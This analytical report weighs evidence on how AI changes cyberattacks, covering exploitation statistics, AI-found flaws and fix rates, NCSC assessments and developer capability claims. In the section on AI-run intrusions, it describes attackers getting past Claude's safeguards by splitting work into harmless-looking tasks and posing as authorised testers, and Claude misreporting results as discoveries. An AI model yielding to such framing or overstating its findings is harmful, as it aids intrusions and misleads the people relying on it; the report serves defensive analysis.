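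VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%, but the total number of flaws had roughly doubled. On these figures, attackers had exploited about 1,400 of 100,222 flaws with seven weeks of the year left, compared with about 670 of 48,150 in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, similarly reports that Google saw the number of exploitations grow by almost 100%. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

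The forecast predicts this increase, but AI may not have written the extra exploits. When researchers publish twice as many flaws, attackers have twice as many to choose from, whatever tools they use.

The 1.4% is also a poor measure of attackers' abilities, because it depends on which flaws they choose to exploit. A criminal group with a working exploit for a popular product has little reason to write another. A flaw in a ticketing program that only three museums use may go unexploited because nobody bothers to attack it. The figure is therefore a minimum for the share of flaws that people can exploit. Attackers could have the ability to exploit 60% of the year's flaws and still use only 1.4% of them.

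The final share for 2026 may also be higher than 1.4%. Attackers had ten months to exploit a flaw published in January, but only days to exploit one published in November.

Attackers have exploited AI-discovered flaws somewhat less often than other flaws. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited about 1% of them, and a VulnCheck researcher said AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, we would expect about six. Two or fewer would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the difference may be real.

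But we would expect a low rate when defenders find flaws first. If the software's maker fixes a flaw before announcing it, attackers can use it only against people who have not updated. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that attackers would have struggled to exploit the same flaws before a fix was available.

### Speed, cost and skill

Laboratory tests show that agents can turn a new patch into an exploit within hours or days. How much this helps attackers depends on how fast their targets install patches. The ratings company Moody's found in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Suppose an attacker used to need two weeks to write an exploit and now needs one day. If the target patches after 90 days, the time available to use the exploit grows from 76 days to 89, an increase of only 17%. If the target patches after 15 days, it grows from one day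 to 14. Faster exploit writing therefore mainly threatens organisations that patch quickly, and it may have little effect on the total number of attacks while many others patch slowly.

Most of the evidence on cost comes from the NCSC, which says that AI has reduced attackers' costs, largely because they can combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. AISI's test runs cost about $10 on average, which suggests that the saving could be large. But a real attacker also has other expenses, such as hiding from the police and collecting a ransom.

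In May 2026, Google reported the first attacker it had seen using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for managing computers, but the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with its use. AI may have helped them obtain a zero-day exploit without giving them the skill to run a large campaign.

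Exploit code that anyone can download might also help people with little skill. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for 2025 and a pace about 40% faster than that year's. But fake AI-written exploits have become common for prominent flaws, and VulnCheck most often rejects submissions because they contain no exploit code. Someone who can't tell a working exploit from a fake may gain little from the extra material.

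### How many AI-found flaws have been fixed

If software makers fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, better agents won't necessarily lead to more attacks. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, mainly through its Glasswing programme. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) critically reviews that ledger. On 2 November, Anthropic reported 37,966 findings and had marked 217 of them as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, it had added 11,813 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed.

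Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and found two reasons why 217 out of 37,966 understates the rate of fixes. Maintainers, the people who look after each project, had released fixes for 629 findings, not 217. Anthropic had also reported only 5,087 of the findings to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they don't know about.

| Fixes counted | Share of all 37,966 findings | Share of the 5,087 reported to maintainers |
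|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 with a released fix | 1.7% | 12.4% |

The fairest estimate is that maintainers fixed 12.4% of the vulnerabilities reported to them. That is still low, but many of the reports were recent, and 4,613 of the 7,349 entries in the public ledger had appeared in the previous eight weeks. The ledger also omits fixes that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made in their own products.

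The main bottleneck is human review. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which its staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic now also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the review to people who are often volunteers.

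Checking these reports can be a lot of work for maintainers. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, received 45 from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still needed a decision. Yet Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. That figure covers the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, and it counts as genuine both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

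Both results could be accurate. Suppose a scanner finds every real flaw in each program it checks but also raises 20 false alarms. In a program with 300 real flaws, 6% of its reports would be wrong, compared with 77% in a heavily audited program with only six flaws left. As software improves, maintainers could therefore need to do more work to confirm each remaining flaw.

Projects that check findings before reporting them may get more fixed. Cornelißen's own site runs a small AI search for flaws, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. He credits his team's checks before it contacts anyone. The sample covers only 15 projects, and he has an interest in the comparison, just as VulnCheck has an interest in selling its data. Owners can also fix their own systems quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes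 far more fixes inside Anthropic than in all the open-source projects its models scanned.

Slow fixes will matter more from January 2027, when Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before it discloses a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. This may push software makers to act sooner, and it gives attackers who have found the same flaw themselves less time to use it before it is disclosed. But if makers fix half of their remaining flaws every 60 days, 71% would still have no fix after 30 days, compared with 35% after 90 days. Unless makers speed up, the 30-day deadline would double the share of serious flaws that become public before anyone can install a fix.

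### What the NCSC has observed

In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and cyber defence within months rather than years. In late September, Martin reported that attacks had not risen to match the record rate of patching. On 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) again reported that experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation.

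Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may not conflict. The 3 November report accompanied an annual review of the year to 31 August, just before the rise began. The later statement also covers only AI-assisted attacks, which would increase if criminals switched from working by hand to using AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

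Google's count of exploited flaws could double without a large rise in attacks on organisations. Attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand, so the count is a poor measure of the number of victims.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, the new attacks use software frameworks that security professionals wrote for authorised testing. The frameworks search faster and more thoroughly than people working without them, adapt immediately after failures and cost little to run. But they exploit only known kinds of weakness, with tools that a typical attacker could already get. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

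These observations support the predictions about speed and cost, but they provide little evidence for the claim that agents will defeat well-defended targets, and no strong evidence against it. An attacker who can get in with a forgotten password has no reason to spend money on a zero-day exploit, so the best agents' abilities might not show up in attacks until easier routes become scarce.

The NCSC also says that the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect. Failed attempts therefore carry a high risk (*d* in the earlier formula) of getting the attacker shut out, if someone acts on the alerts. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. The noise could also explain part of the reported rise, because defenders recognise noisy AI-assisted attacks more easily than quiet ones.

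### The NCSC's assessment to 2028

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want. The agency makes several more specific forecasts for the period to 2028:

- Someone will "highly likely" use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure.
- China and Russia will routinely use AI in their cyber operations.
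- Attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which covers a speech by the NCSC's chief executive.

NCSC assessments use a fixed scale of probability terms, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80–90% and "likely" roughly 55–75%. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) adds that the agency considers China best equipped to carry out such an attack.

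These forecasts could come true even if the success rate were low. A single ransomware attack with AI-powered malware would fulfil the first, even if hundreds of others failed. The third concerns old systems with known flaws, which are much easier targets than the hardened networks in the strongest version of the forecast.

In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and lead to more frequent and intense attacks. The rise since September 2026 fits that prediction, although even a small increase would count as "more frequent".

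In the longer term, the NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. It warns that realising this advantage will take investment and discipline. Chismon's view that AI currently favours attackers is compatible with this longer-term forecast. The government has begun to use AI on its own networks. One trial, Project DROMOS, found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. A planned £70 million centre will extend the search to critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

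### Intrusions that AI largely carried out

The best-known case dates from September 2025. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them and stole data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work.

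The human attackers chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as when to move from exploring a network to exploiting it and which data to take. To get past the model's safeguards, they divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security company with authorised tests. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

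The success rate was far below 100%, or about 10% if "a small number" meant three. But today's models are much more capable, and some attacks may have failed because Anthropic closed the accounts when it discovered the campaign. The case shows that AI could do most of the work of a real intrusion by 2025, while people still made the most important decisions. Anthropic is the only source for most of these details.

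In October 2026, attackers compromised the European Commission, reportedly with an AI framework called Artex. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC currently considers Artex the most prominent framework of this kind, so the breach is probably a better example of present-day attacks than the 2025 campaign. But the breach doesn't show how often Artex succeeds, because reporters don't hear about the organisations it failed to enter.

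Models have also entered real systems without any criminal directing them. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so while the companies were testing the models' security skills. Most of the models used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords or keys. These incidents are some evidence that agents' skills carry over from tests to real systems, but only for systems with simple weaknesses.

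### Weighing what developers claim

AI developers are often the main source of information about what their models can do, and they benefit when people think their models are powerful. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of Mythos Preview is a good example of how to treat such claims. Anthropic had said the model was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI examined the two claims separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

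For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and adjusted some of them for tasks that may be impossible. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found that some of the tests behind that impression had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

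Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but not clearly an advance in finding flaws on a fixed budget. The number of serious flaws that 21 organisations published was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI therefore looked for a program that other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. It chose curl, where Mythos Preview found almost nothing new.

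The same checks apply to later claims. For example, OpenAI's 948 Linux kernel exploits are strong evidence that its model can write exploits in large numbers. To judge how much better the model is than earlier ones, a forecaster would need to know what an older model achieves on the same flaws with the same budget.

Epoch AI also addressed the argument that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not caused a catastrophe. It predicted that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, software makers would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so the quiet months after its launch did not test this prediction. The spread of capable open-weight models will test it better.

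### What field data cannot show

Reports of real attacks rarely include the failures. A hundred breaches could result from 100 attacks that all worked or from 10,000 of which 1% worked. The list of victims would look the same in both cases, although the first would strongly support the forecast and the second would be evidence against it. Defenders do see some failed attempts, but they often can't tell whether AI made them or whether ten attempts came from one attacker or ten.

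The data also leave out attacks that nobody notices. Suppose defenders detect 60% of 1,000 attacks in one year and 40% of 1,500 in the next. They would count 600 both times, even though attacks had risen by half. If agents become harder to detect, defenders could record fewer attacks even as more succeed.

Even when defenders find an attack, they may not recognise that the attacker used AI. In the May case, Google inferred it from signs such as an invented severity score and unusually tidy, textbook-style code. If an attacker removed those signs, the code might look human-written, so counts of AI-assisted attacks are probably too low.

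It is also hard to know what would have happened if defenders had done less. Google's discovery may have prevented a large attack in May, but the attack might have failed anyway because of the criminals' mistakes. Maintainers fixed 629 flaws after Anthropic reported them. If attackers would otherwise have exploited 1.4% of those flaws, the fixes stopped them from exploiting about nine. The number could be close to zero if attackers would never have found the flaws, or much higher if they had capable agents searching for them.

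About 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates, and VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If other defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably can too. But some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice, so the share that other people found independently is uncertain.

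Decoy systems could fill some of these gaps. A researcher could put a thousand copies of ordinary business software online, give them known flaws and different levels of protection, and record every attack, successful or not. This would give a success rate for each level of protection. Repeating the experiment every few months would show whether attacks were succeeding more often, and whether that was true for well-protected systems or only for those with basic mistakes. Skilled attackers might recognise the decoys and avoid them, so the results would be most reliable for cheap, automated attacks like those the NCSC has described.
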